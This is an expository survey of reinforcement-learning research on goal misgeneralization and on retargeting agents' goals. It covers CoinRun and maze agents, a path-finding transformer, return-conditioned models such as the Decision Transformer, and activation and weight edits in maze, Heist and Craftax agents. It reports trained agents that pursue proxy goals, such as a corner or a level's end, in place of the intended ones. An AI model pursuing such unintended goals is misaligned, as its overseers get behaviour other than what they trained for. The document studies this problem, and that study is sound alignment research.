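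Langosco and colleagues found the same problem in mazes. Agents trained with cheese always in the top-right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent was trained to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line. In mazes with a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time (102 trials, excluding those where the red line was in the way). *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this preference for colour over shape in a five-by-five maze without dead ends. It reports preference and capability separately, since even an agent that moves at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out.

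An agent can keep its skill and ignore the goal if the goal never varies in training. The policy can be written as *π*(*s*, *c*), where *c* is the position of the coin and *s* is everything else. If the coin is always at the right-hand end in training, two policies that act the same for that value of *c* earn the same reward, even if they act differently for every other value. The obstacles do vary, and a policy that ignored them would soon fail, so training has to produce an agent that responds to obstacles but need not produce one that responds to the coin.

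Varying the goal's location more during training removes the ambiguity. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it much more reliably. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agent then went to coins anywhere. The mazes required more variety. As the region containing the cheese in training grew from size 1 to 16, agents got better at reaching cheese placed at random, but they kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

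To tell goal misgeneralization from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path *τ*. One is that the agent is trying to reach some square, and the other is that it follows a fixed rule about what is directly in front of it. They count the path as goal-directed if

*p*<sub>agent</sub>(*τ*) > *p*<sub>device</sub>(*τ*),

which means that the first explanation makes the path more probable. On a 20-by-20 grid, they generated paths that always led to the old goal and paths that wandered at random until they met a familiar route. The measure gave the first type a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed and the second about 7%. But a table of arrows to the old exit would also produce the first type of path, so the measure detects competent pursuit of a goal rather than search.

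The CoinRun agent also shows that one network can contain two different substitutes for the intended goal. It learned a policy and a value function together. The values were highest at the wall that ends each level, and adding a coin made no discernible difference to them. When the experimenters made this wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far, even though its value function was highest just before the wall. Replacing the goal in the value function might therefore leave the policy unchanged.

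These results do not show that the agents lack a replaceable goal. An agent heading for the end of the level may represent that target internally, and moving the coin doesn't change that representation, as with the green arrow in Hubinger's example. The results also do not show that the agents search. Langosco and colleagues say their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, in which a model learns an optimization process of its own.

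### Following the goal through a transformer

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) traces how the goal in the input leads to a plan in one small network, a six-layer transformer trained to find paths in trees. Each tree has 16 points, or nodes, and branches from a root down to end points called leaves. The input lists the tree's connections in random order, then a leaf as the goal, then the root. The network must output the nodes on the path from root to goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it got 99.7% of 15,000 new ones completely right. There are about 2 × 10²⁰ possible trees, so it can't have memorized them.

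The network works backwards from the goal. If the goal is node 3 and the list contains the connections 9→4, 4→7 and 7→3, the steps are:

1. The first layer stores each connection's upper node alongside its lower one. It also copies the goal, 3, to the position where the network will produce its answer.
2. The second layer finds the connection that ends in 3 and copies its upper node, 7.
3. The third layer finds the connection that ends in 7 and copies 4.
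4. The fourth layer finds the connection that ends in 4 and copies the root, 9.

The node just below the root on this chain is 4, so the network outputs 4 as its first step. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), a theoretical study of the same type of task, explains why starting from the goal is easier. A node can have several nodes below it but only one above, so the path from the goal up to the root never branches.

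To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a layer's output with the output it produced for a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. If the layer only supplies that node, the swap should not reduce performance. For paths of up to five steps, the network kept close to 100% of its performance.

Six layers allow only five steps up the tree. For longer paths, the network also climbs from several other nodes at the same time, stores the partial paths at unused positions in the input and joins any that overlap. It starts this before it has processed the goal, so the same partial paths can be used for many goals. If this is not enough, it uses a heuristic that can be wrong, favouring nodes that have others below them.

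The chain of steps is therefore a planner that accepts new goals and works out the route when needed. It is less clear whether it counts as search. Climbing from the goal doesn't require comparing candidates, since each node has only one possible predecessor, but joining partial paths does require selecting the ones that fit. The goals are also all of one kind. Brinkmann and colleagues caution that large language models may not use similar mechanisms for this task.

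### What competence with many goals implies

No such map exists for most networks, so it would be useful if an agent's success with many goals could by itself prove something about its internals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this type. The theorem applies to an agent that can see the whole state of a finite environment and can get from any state to any other. The agent's goals are sequences of up to *n* subgoals, or choices between such sequences. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

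Let *P* be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem says that an outsider can estimate *P* from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

If *P* is 0.5, *δ* is 0.1 and *n* is 101, the error is at most about 0.07. Longer sequences of subgoals make the estimate more accurate.

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose a step to the right on ice succeeds with an unknown probability *P*. The agent attempts the step 100 times. It can meet the goal with either at most *k* successful steps or more than *k*, but its first action must commit it to one of the two. A competent agent picks the more likely option. If its choice switches when *k* is about 70, then *P* is about 0.7.

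In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate probabilities even though their agents failed completely at some goals. The average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. A second theorem shows that nothing can be recovered from an agent that is good only at goals it must achieve with its next action. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that can't see everything and shows that a narrower set of goals is enough.

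None of this proves that the agent searches. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The method needs only the agent's choices, so it would work equally well on a huge lookup table that made the same choices.

The 9,900 arrows for the ten-by-ten maze are a simple case. For any two neighbouring squares, we can look up the first square's arrow for an exit on the second. That arrow points at the second square exactly when there is no wall between them. Checking all 180 pairs of neighbours lets us draw a complete map of the walls, although a walker who follows the arrows never uses a map or compares routes.

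## Sequence models asked for returns and goals absent from their data

The agents in the previous section received a place, a picture or an arrangement of blocks as their goal. A return-conditioned model instead receives the total reward its user wants, as a number, and outputs the actions that accompanied such a reward in its training data.

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, presented this as a reversal of normal reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to predict rewards and uses the predictions to choose actions. In upside-down reinforcement learning, the reward is an input and the system predicts the action. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (2024) writes the function it learns as

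*f*(*s*, *d*<sub>r</sub>, *d*<sub>t</sub>) = *a*,

where *d*<sub>r</sub> is the desired reward and *d*<sub>t</sub> is the time allowed for earning it. Training needs only recordings of past behaviour, good or bad. For each moment in a recording, the system receives the situation and the reward that followed, and learns to reproduce the action.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to transformers. Its model reads a sequence of situations, actions and returns-to-go, which are the sums of all rewards from each moment to the end. Suppose each step in the ten-by-ten maze gives a reward of −1 and a walker stands 12 steps from the exit. A request for −12 calls for the direct route, and −20 for a route with eight wasted steps. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just received from the requested return, so −12 becomes −11.

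This looks like retargeting, because the weights stay fixed and a new number at the input changes what the model does. Chen and colleagues found that requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task they tried. The two returns matched almost perfectly in the game Pong and with two simulated walking robots.

However, these requests all ask for a given amount of a fixed reward. If the exit moves, a requested return can't express the change, because every return in the data counts steps to the old exit. Some variants accept a wider range of requests. *RvS* (2021) describes a common framework for models conditioned on a return and models conditioned on a target situation. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows a list of returns, one for each of several rewards, so a user could ask for three keys and forty steps.

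### A policy made from recordings

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive what such a model would learn from unlimited data:

*P*(*a* | *s*, *R*) = *P*(*a* | *s*) × *P*(*R* | *s*, *a*) / *P*(*R* | *s*).

Every probability on the right-hand side describes the recordings. *P*(*a* | *s*) is how often action *a* occurred in situation *s*. The fraction compares how often return *R* followed that action with how often it followed the situation in general. Requesting *R* therefore gives more weight to actions that *R* followed more often than usual. Applying the formula doesn't require comparing plans, so a model could follow it perfectly, and obey many different requests, without searching.

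If asking for a high return mainly makes a model imitate the best recordings in its data, copying only those recordings should work about as well. Chen and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, scoring an expert at 100. The Decision Transformer averaged 56.1, a model that copied the best 10% of the data averaged 56.7, and one that copied everything averaged 39.5. On Atari games, with much less data, the Decision Transformer did far better than copying the best 10%, so it can also learn something useful from poor recordings.

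### Luck

Suppose a safe action always pays 5, while a gamble pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Half of the recordings show each action. If the user asks for 10, the formula gives

*P*(gamble | 10) = 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1.

The model always gambles because every recording that earned 10 contains a gamble. It earns 1 on average, whereas choosing between the two actions at random would earn 3 on average and the safe action would earn 5.

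Asking for a return of 10 changes the goal, but it also works like a belief edit, such as the change to the thermostat's sensor. The gamble never fails in recordings with that return, so the model acts as if the gamble were certain to succeed.

A user who asked for 5 would get the safe action, but would first have to know to ask for 5. In some environments, no request reliably produces the best action. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example with two actions that each return either 1 or 0. Suppose the good action returns 1 nine times in ten but appears in only 10% of the recordings, while the bad action returns 1 one time in ten and appears in the other 90%. Then 9% of all recordings show the good action returning 1 and another 9% show the bad action returning 1, so a model asked for 1 picks each action half the time. Its average return is 0.5, compared with 0.9 for the good action.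 Asking for 0 gives an even lower average.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, prove when a model trained this way can reliably meet a request, assuming unlimited data. It can do so if and only if

*P*(next situation | history) = *P*(next situation | history, *R*),

where the history includes the actions so far. In other words, knowing the final return must not help anyone predict how chance events turned out. The gamble violates this condition, because a return of 10 raises the probability of a payout from 0.1 to 1.

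Their repair, called ESPER, replaces the return of each recording with an average:

1. One network sorts the recordings into groups, and another tries to predict each next situation with the help of the group label. Training penalizes labels that improve these predictions and rewards labels that help predict the agent's actions. The labels then reflect what the agent did, and not how lucky it was.
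2. A further network learns the average return of each group.
3. A return-conditioned model trains on these averages in place of the actual returns.

In the example, the gambles would form a group with an average of 1, and the safe choices would form a group with an average of 5. No label of 10 would exist, so a request for the highest label in the data would select the safe action.

Paster and colleagues compared the methods on tasks where the best possible average is 1. In a small gambling task, the ordinary return-conditioned model scored −0.02 and ESPER scored 1.0. In a version of the puzzle game 2048, the ordinary model scored 0.57 and ESPER scored 0.81. Increasing the 2048 data twentyfold, to 5 million frames, did not help the ordinary model. In Connect Four against a partly random opponent, ESPER scored 0.99, but the paper gives two different best scores for the ordinary model, 0.8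 and 0.2. ESPER needs a reasonably good prediction network, and its training can be sensitive to settings.

Gathering new data during training doesn't always fix the problem either. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022) reports that the method can fail to converge where outcomes depend on chance.

### Returns that the data rarely or never contain

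Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove that conditioning on a return works under three conditions:

- **Coverage:** from every starting situation, at least a fraction *α* of the recordings earn the requested return.
- **Near-determinism:** each action has one usual result in each situation, and any other result has a probability of at most *ε*.
- **Consistency:** after each step, the request falls by the reward received, as it does in the Decision Transformer.

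If each reward is between 0 and 1 and an attempt lasts *H* steps, the average shortfall is then at most

*ε*(1/*α* + 2)*H*².

When *ε* is 0, so is the shortfall. With unlimited data from a deterministic environment, a user can therefore retarget the model to any return that the data cover. If we rescale the gamble's rewards so that 10 becomes 1, then *ε* is 0.1, *α* is 0.05 and *H* is 1, so the limit is 0.1 × 22 = 2.2. This limit is uninformative because it exceeds the largest possible return. The actual shortfall is 0.9.

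Unlimited data is a large assumption. In another example, the first move leads to one of two branches. On the better branch, the right action earns a reward of 1, but the recorded behaviour takes it only 10% of the time. On the worse branch, the right action earns 0.5, and the recorded behaviour takes it half the time. A return of 3 requires three right actions on the better branch, which has probability 0.1³ = 0.001, or six on the worse one, which has probability 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016. Requesting a return of 3 therefore makes the worse branch more likely.

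The worse branch can produce any return up to *H*/2 but none higher, so only a request for more than *H*/2 reliably selects the better branch. The recorded behaviour achieves such a return with probability at most 10<sup>−*H*/2</sup>, or one recording in ten billion for a 20-step attempt. A method that learns values needs recordings of the individual steps, but not a recording in which everything goes right.

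A similar problem appeared in a simulation with a moving point. The recordings were random walks, and the goal region in the middle gave a reward of 1 per step. When a surrounding ring subtracted 1 per step, most walks that reached the goal lost more reward in the ring than they gained at the goal, and the return-conditioned models never learned to achieve a positive total. When the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal, they performed well, though not as well as IQL, a method that learns values from recordings. The recorded movement was the same in both cases, so the models' performance depended heavily on how the reward scored it.

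If the requested return is higher than any in the data, *P*(*R* | *s*) is 0 and the formula is undefined. The model's behavior then depends on how its network extrapolates. Requesting such a return sometimes works. In the game Seaquest, Chen and colleagues obtained returns above the highest in the data. But the training objective does not ensure that requesting a higher return leads to better play.

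Choosing a sensible request can therefore be difficult. Models trained on many games often choose their own requests, on the assumption that higher returns indicate more expert play. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) points out that this method depends on the data fitting that assumption. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) defines a request as feasible only if some available action has an expected return equal or arbitrarily close to it. In the gamble example, only 1 and 5 are feasible. If a user asks for 10, the safe action misses the request by 5 and the gamble by 9, so by this measure the safe action is the better response.

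Requests within the data's range can fail too. In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested several descendants of the Decision Transformer and consistently found a significant gap between requested and achieved returns. With HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing the request had almost no effect, although the original Decision Transformer had matched its requests almost perfectly on this and other tasks. The results might differ because the models were trained on different recordings. A model is unlikely to learn to use the request if most of its recordings earned similar returns.

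### Routes that no recording contains

Suppose some recordings go from A to B and others from B to C, but none go from A to C. Combining the pieces into a route from A to C is called stitching. A goal-conditioned model was never trained on situation A with goal C, so its training objective doesn't determine what it should do in that case.

Value learning can make the connection. Let A, B and C be squares 1, 3 and 5 of the corridor. The recordings from 3 to 5 give square 3 its value for the goal at 5, and the Bellman equation passes this back to squares 2 and 1, although no recording goes from 1 to 5.

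Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested stitching with the moving point. In one set of recordings, some walks went up from the start and others went from the left side to the goal. A simple network that received only the current situation and the requested return did almost as well as the value-learning methods. The Decision Transformer, which also reads its history, failed completely. In the data, every walk with that history had continued to the top. When the experimenters added walks that went right from the start, the simple network failed as well. It had succeeded earlier by following the most common behaviour until it reached familiar situations, not by using the requested return.

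Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, found the same sort of false success in environments with five and seven situations. They trained ten Decision Transformers per environment on goals instead of returns, each from different random starting weights. In the smaller environment, three models completed a route absent from the data, but they ignored the goal and always took the same action in the starting situation, which happened to be correct. The other seven responded only to the goal. In the larger environment, all ten succeeded, but again by ignoring the goal. When the researchers changed the data so that the correct first action depended on the goal, none of the ten succeeded in either environment.

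A model can therefore reach a single new goal by acting the same way whatever goal it is given, so a retargeting test needs goals that require different moves.

Ghugare and colleagues then found that most of the supposedly new pairs of start and goal in a widely used set of simulated mazes were already in the training data, which may explain why earlier models had seemed able to stitch. They recorded new data in which each walker stayed in its own region, with small overlaps between regions, and tested routes from one region to another. The Decision Transformer and the simple network both performed poorly. Increasing the data tenfold, to 10 million steps, barely helped the Decision Transformer, and adding layers had no effect.

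Changing the training goals did help. Suppose a recording goes from A to B. The program finds another recording that passes near B, follows it to a later point C, and uses C as the goal for the first recording. The model then learns that the step from A towards B is also a step towards C. Changing the goals in half of the training examples this way improved both models on 5 of 6 maze tasks, and raised success by up to 2.5 times across 10 environments.

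In one task that used returns, the agent earned 1 for each of two keys, but each recording showed only one key being collected. At test time, the experimenters asked for a return of 2. The altered training data improved the simple network's performance on this task, so a network can sometimes reach a return higher than any in its data. Here, the higher return combined behaviors that the recordings showed separately.

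The method has to judge which situations are near each other. It may treat two points on opposite sides of a wall as close, and would then teach the model a route that doesn't exist. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) notes that such methods may choose unreachable goals. Some value-learning methods choose goals at random, which can also produce unreachable ones. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) gives an example in which the goal is unreachable in most of the resulting pairs.

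### Whether value learning or search restores the ability

We can tell a faulty training objective from missing data by imagining unlimited recordings from the same sources. The winning recordings would still all show gambles, and walkers from A would still never continue to C. In both cases the recordings contain the information needed for the right choice, but the objective doesn't use it. High returns that are possible but rare would eventually appear, so their absence is a data problem, although learning from whole recordings greatly increases the amount of data needed. If nobody ever crossed from B to C, no method could learn that part of the route from the recordings.

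Value learning addresses the faults in the objective. It averages over lucky and unlucky outcomes, and CQL, another method that learns values from recordings, scored a perfect 1.0 in the gambling task. Value learning can also combine pieces of different recordings into one route. In a maze example from *QHyer* (2026), IQL did this to get a four-legged robot to the goal, while the Decision Transformer failed. The QHyer method also succeeded. It still learns by imitation, but conditions on an estimated value instead of the recorded return.

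*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of learning values. Temporal difference learning updates a value from the estimate for the next situation, as in the corridor, while Monte Carlo learning uses only the rewards that followed. The results complicate the usual view that only temporal difference learning can stitch.

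Their agents moved boxes on an open grid. In one test, the agents practised with some boxes already in place and then had to place them all. In another, they practised moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. Both methods could stitch. Temporal difference learning was only slightly better, and network size made a much larger difference.

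Extra layers did not help the Decision Transformer, but it imitated fixed recordings, whereas Bortkiewicz's agents learned values for actions and gathered their own data. The results suggest that larger networks help value learners stitch, but don't show that they would help imitators.

Stitching performance in the test with quarters also fell quickly as the number of boxes grew, even with temporal difference learning. An agent might leave one box in the middle quarter and carry another to the goal, producing an arrangement it never saw during training. Bortkiewicz and colleagues conclude that temporal difference learning is neither necessary nor sufficient for stitching.

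Value learning can also do poorly when a reward comes long after the action that earned it. Chen and colleagues used a task in which the agent must pick up a key in the first room to open a door in the third. After training on 10,000 recordings of random actions, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and CQL, a value-learning method, 13.3%. They also tested a hopping robot with all rewards delayed to the end of each attempt. On one set of recordings, the delay lowered CQL's score from 48.6 to 2.0, but the Decision Transformer's only from 82.7 to 78.5.

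Search can also join routes. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) connects pieces of recordings in a graph. If the graph links A to B and B to C, a path search can return a route from A to C that nobody recorded. *ASTRO* (2025) instead uses a model of how the environment works to generate new recordings that bridge old ones, then trains on the result. It reports substantial gains on OGBench, the set of tests on which most methods had failed to join short recordings in the giant maze. Because this method adds planning during training, the final policy need not search.

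Search can solve the problem of luck only if it uses the probabilities that apply before anyone knows the return. If its predictions depend on the requested return, a request for 10 makes the model predict that the gamble will succeed, and the search will choose the gamble. The search also needs a model of the relevant steps, which recordings from elsewhere may not supply.

A method can also raise a model's best score while making it less retargetable. Yang and Zhang observe that several newer models are trained directly towards high-value actions. These models reach good peak scores but tend to pursue high returns even when the user asks for low ones. In the maze, such a model would take the direct route whether the user asked for a return of −12 or −20.

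Their own method uses values only to put requests in order. It changes the request by a random amount *δ* and checks whether the estimated value *Q* of the chosen action changes in the same direction:

sign(*δ*) × [*Q*(*s*, *a*<sub>*R*+*δ*</sub>) − *Q*(*s*, *a*<sub>*R*</sub>)] ≥ 0.

Here *a*<sub>*R*</sub> is the action the model chooses for request *R*. Training penalizes violations, so larger requests should lead to actions with higher expected returns. If the data cover every action, an extremely large request provably makes the model choose the action with the highest estimated value. Such a request therefore has a definite meaning even though no recording has a return that high.

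Yang and Zhang report better agreement between requested and achieved returns, and competitive scores. They also used the model for a task in which HalfCheetah must run at a specified speed, changing only the requested return, not the weights. This is a real change of task, but an unusually convenient one, because HalfCheetah's original reward depends mainly on forward speed and different returns therefore already correspond to different speeds. A goal such as standing on one leg would not correspond to a particular return.

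## Experiments that edit goals inside trained game-playing agents

An agent that ignores a new goal in its input may still have an internal goal that someone could replace. Several researchers have looked for such a goal by editing the activations or weights of trained agents and observing what the agents then did.

### A maze agent with two destinations

Mini and colleagues studied one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues used to demonstrate goal misgeneralization. Its network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The agent sees the whole maze as a 64-by-64 colour image and chooses among five actions, moving in one of four directions or staying still. It has no memory of earlier steps. Training lasted 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes without loops. The agent started in the bottom-left corner and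 earned a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner.

When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 runs in mazes where the routes to these two places split at a fork. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the runs. They could predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: the straight lines from the cheese to the corner and to the fork, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. The shorter each distance was, the more likely the agent was to get the cheese.

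It is strange that the straight-line distance from the fork to the reward affects the agent's choice, since the agent has to walk around the walls. If it only weighed the reward against the time needed to reach it, the number of steps would be enough to predict its choice. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has several goals, and that the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues.

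### Channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network, 32,768 activations form 128 grids, called channels, of 16 × 16 numbers each. Each position in a grid corresponds to a region of the maze. Mini and colleagues compared the activations for the same maze with and without cheese, then looked through the channels that differed. Channel 55 had positive numbers where the cheese was and negative numbers elsewhere. Setting the channel to zero made the agent slightly less inclined to seek cheese and had no other visible effect. They visually identified eleven channels whose positive numbers moved when the cheese moved.

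A network can contain such a pattern without using it, so they also swapped the channels between mazes:

1. Run the network on maze A and on maze B.
2. Run it on maze A again, but replace the eleven channels with their values from maze B.
3. Check whether the most likely action at the fork in maze A has changed.

If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, a swap between mazes with cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, such a swap changed the agent's most likely action in 11% of cases, which suggests that the channels also carry some other information. When the cheese was in different places, the swap changed the action in 40% of cases. This figure would be well below 100% even if the channels worked perfectly, because the same move at the fork often leads toward both positions, and the agent often heads for the corner anyway.

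In another test, on 30 mazes, Mini and colleagues compared these channels with eleven others chosen at random. They measured the average change in the action probabilities over every open square:

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the cheese was elsewhere, but the difference was smaller than Mini and colleagues expected. Averaging over the whole maze may partly explain this, because most squares keep the same best move when a target moves, just as most of the arrows in the table stay the same.

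### Moving the target with one activation

Mini and colleagues then set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze, and let the network finish its computation. The agent often ignored the real cheese and walked to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited position.

Unlike redrawing the table of arrows, this edit specifies the new goal without supplying the route. Choosing one of 256 positions takes eight bits, and those bits contain nothing about the walls. The network itself has to turn the position into a series of moves. (Whether the edit changes what the agent pursues or only where it takes the cheese to be is a separate question.)

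The edit did not work everywhere. To measure how well it worked, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn and calculated how likely the agent was to walk straight there. If the one direct path to a square has *t* steps, the probability of walking it without a wrong step or a pause is

*π*(*a*₀ | *s*₀) × *π*(*a*₁ | *s*₁) × … × *π*(*a*<sub>*t*−1</sub> | *s*<sub>*t*−1</sub>),

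where *π*(*a*<sub>*i*</sub> | *s*<sub>*i*</sub>) is the probability of the correct action on the path's square *s*<sub>*i*</sub>. This product falls with distance even if the agent is equally reliable at every step. With a probability of 0.9 per step, it is 0.59 for five steps and 0.12 for twenty. Taking the *t*-th root removes this effect:

*P*<sub>path</sub> = [*π*(*a*₀ | *s*₀) × … × *π*(*a*<sub>*t*−1</sub> | *s*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)]<sup>1/*t*</sup>.

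The result is the geometric mean of the step probabilities, which is 0.9 for both paths. Mini and colleagues call it the normalized path probability.

On 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average of 0.647 over all open squares. Setting one activation to +1.0 in each of the eleven channels raised the average to 0.695. An agent that chose among its five actions at random would score 0.2.

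On a twenty-step path, a score of 0.695 means the agent has a 0.07% chance of walking directly to the target, and a score of 0.647 means a 0.02% chance. These scores are not success rates, because the agent may still arrive after a pause or a detour, which the measure doesn't count. The score can also be high when the agent usually fails. If the agent takes nineteen steps along corridors with a probability of 0.99 each, but takes the one turn that leads to the target with a probability of 0.01, its score is about 0.79, although it almost always goes the wrong way. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing different edits on the same squares than for judging whether any one edit succeeded.

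### Why real cheese works better and distant squares resist

Moving the real cheese to a square raised the score more than editing all eleven channels did. Mini and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits they did not find. Moving the cheese changes the input image, so every circuit that responds to cheese receives the new position. The edit changes only a few activations partway through the network, so any circuit that bypasses them still receives an image with no cheese in it. Even in the channels they did find, the edit may be a poor substitute for real cheese, because it inserts a single large number where cheese produces a pattern of positive and negative numbers.

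Squares far from the path between the start and the top-right corner were the hardest to target. The unedited agent rarely goes to them, so the edit must raise the score more, and it must counter the agent's tendency to head for the corner when it reaches the fork. The network also responds more weakly to cheese far from the corner, real or not. When Mini and colleagues swapped in channels from mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the agent usually went to the top-right corner instead. Still, editing the channels raised the score above the unedited agent's at every distance from the usual path.

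The edits also worked less well in larger mazes. In their first account of the work, Mini and colleagues had the opposite impression because one large maze seemed easy to retarget, so a few examples can be misleading about how well such edits work.

All these goals were to reach a particular square. Most of the squares were new goals in that they had never held cheese in training. But the agent already went to real cheese in many such squares, so the edit mainly gave access to an ability the agent had already shown when the cheese was moved.

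### Adding and subtracting an attraction

Mini and colleagues also edited all 32,768 activations at once. With the agent at the starting square, they recorded the activations with and without cheese in the maze and called the difference the cheese vector. Across 100 mazes, subtracting this vector at every later step made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese. Adding random numbers of similar size made the agent somewhat incoherent instead, so the effect didn't come from general damage.

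A cheese vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position, so the vector seems to be tied to a location rather than to cheese in general. Adding the vector instead of subtracting it had almost no effect, possibly because the network's response to the cheese was already as strong as it could be.

They made a second vector by altering a maze so that the agent could reach a square further up in the top-right corner, then taking the difference in activations between the original and altered mazes. Adding this vector drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent avoid the corner, so each vector worked in only one direction. When they added the corner vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, the agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

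The maze edits partly retargeted the agent to new instances of the same kind of goal, reaching a square. Subtracting the cheese vector removed one reason to visit a square. None of the edits gave the agent a new kind of goal, such as avoiding a square.

### Several targets in Heist

Later work extended these experiments to Heist, a game in which the agent collects up to three keys, opens the matching locks and then takes a gem. The keys always come in the order blue, green, red. The researcher trained a smaller network, with five convolutional layers, for about 800 million steps on unlimited levels. The network mastered the game.

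Because the keys are useful only in that order, the agent could have learned the order as a habit. To test this, the researcher built a cross-shaped maze without locks and put one object in each arm. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time.

In this network, the same channels responded to all four objects, but at different average levels. As the agent walked towards an object, their activation rose and fell in almost the same way whichever object it was, with an average correlation of 0.956 in the third layer and 0.931 in the fourth. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as a larger set of simpler features, did not separate the objects either.

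The researcher therefore tried adding the same number to every activation in a layer. Adding 4.8 in the fourth layer made the agent take the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key 52% of the time. Adding 0.30 in the second layer made it take the red key 75% of the time. It was harder to steer the agent to the gem, where the best rate was 50% with an edit to the first layer, compared with 12% in the second and 3% in the fourth. The agent usually still reached an object. Difference vectors like those from the maze agent were much less effective on this agent.

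The activation levels seem to reflect how much of the game is left. Negative activations cover the places the agent still has to visit, and they return towards zero as it collects each object. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. Adding a positive number makes the activations resemble a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. The edit could therefore change what the agent takes to be finished without changing the order of its goals. This doesn't explain why subtracting a number leads the agent to the red key, and the researcher had no firm explanation either.

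A more precise edit set the activations to zero in chosen regions of the maze. When the researcher zeroed the activations in three arms of the cross, the agent went to the remaining arm every time. This also happened when the researcher shuffled the objects, so the edit's effect depended on location, regardless of which object was there. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect.

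The researcher calls this repulsion, but the arms of the cross are dead ends, so an agent that was merely indifferent to an arm would have no reason to enter it either. A test for avoidance would be to put the zeroed region on the shortest route to the target and see whether the agent takes a longer one.

Experimenters could make the Heist agent pursue objects in a new order, such as going for the red key or the gem first, but every object they could select was one it had already learned to collect. They also had to find the adjustment by trial and error, because nobody could predict which number would make the agent pursue which object. Most of the results come from one version of one small network.

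### Grafting new objectives in Craftax

An agent trained on a single maze or a fixed order of keys has little reason to develop a planner that accepts many goals. Thomas Bush therefore chose a richer game for *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?*, which was inspired by Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search. In Craftax, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft, an agent has to survive, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools, and it earns rewards for a long list of achievements. Many achievements depend on others. For example, mining iron requires a stone pickaxe, and mining stone requires a wooden one. If Wentworth's argument about subproblems is right, a game like this should encourage a general search to develop. The agent was a transformer with about five million weights. It received recent observations as well as the current one and trained for a billion steps.

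Bush first looked for a goal in the activations. He trained linear probes, small classifiers that take a weighted sum of activations, to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather, the next item it would make and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were baseline probes that received only the raw observation. For example, the observation is enough to predict that an agent that has no wood and is standing next to a tree will probably gather wood. Using the probes' weights as steering vectors did not make the agent pursue other goals.

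Bush concluded that the agent doesn't explicitly represent its goals, but the comparison with the baseline can't establish this by itself. In the maze agent, the cheese's position is also visible in the picture, so probes on the activations might do no better than probes on the picture, yet editing channel 55 still redirects the agent. Bush's failed steering attempts are more relevant evidence, but they rule out only the vectors he tried.

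He had more success with the weights. He trained the agent for another 50 million steps on each of twelve new reward schemes, with a heavy penalty for changing the weights. The schemes rewarded only one thing each:

- killing cows, snails, zombies or skeletons
- making torches or arrows
- gathering coal, iron, stone or wood
- placing stone on water or on lava.

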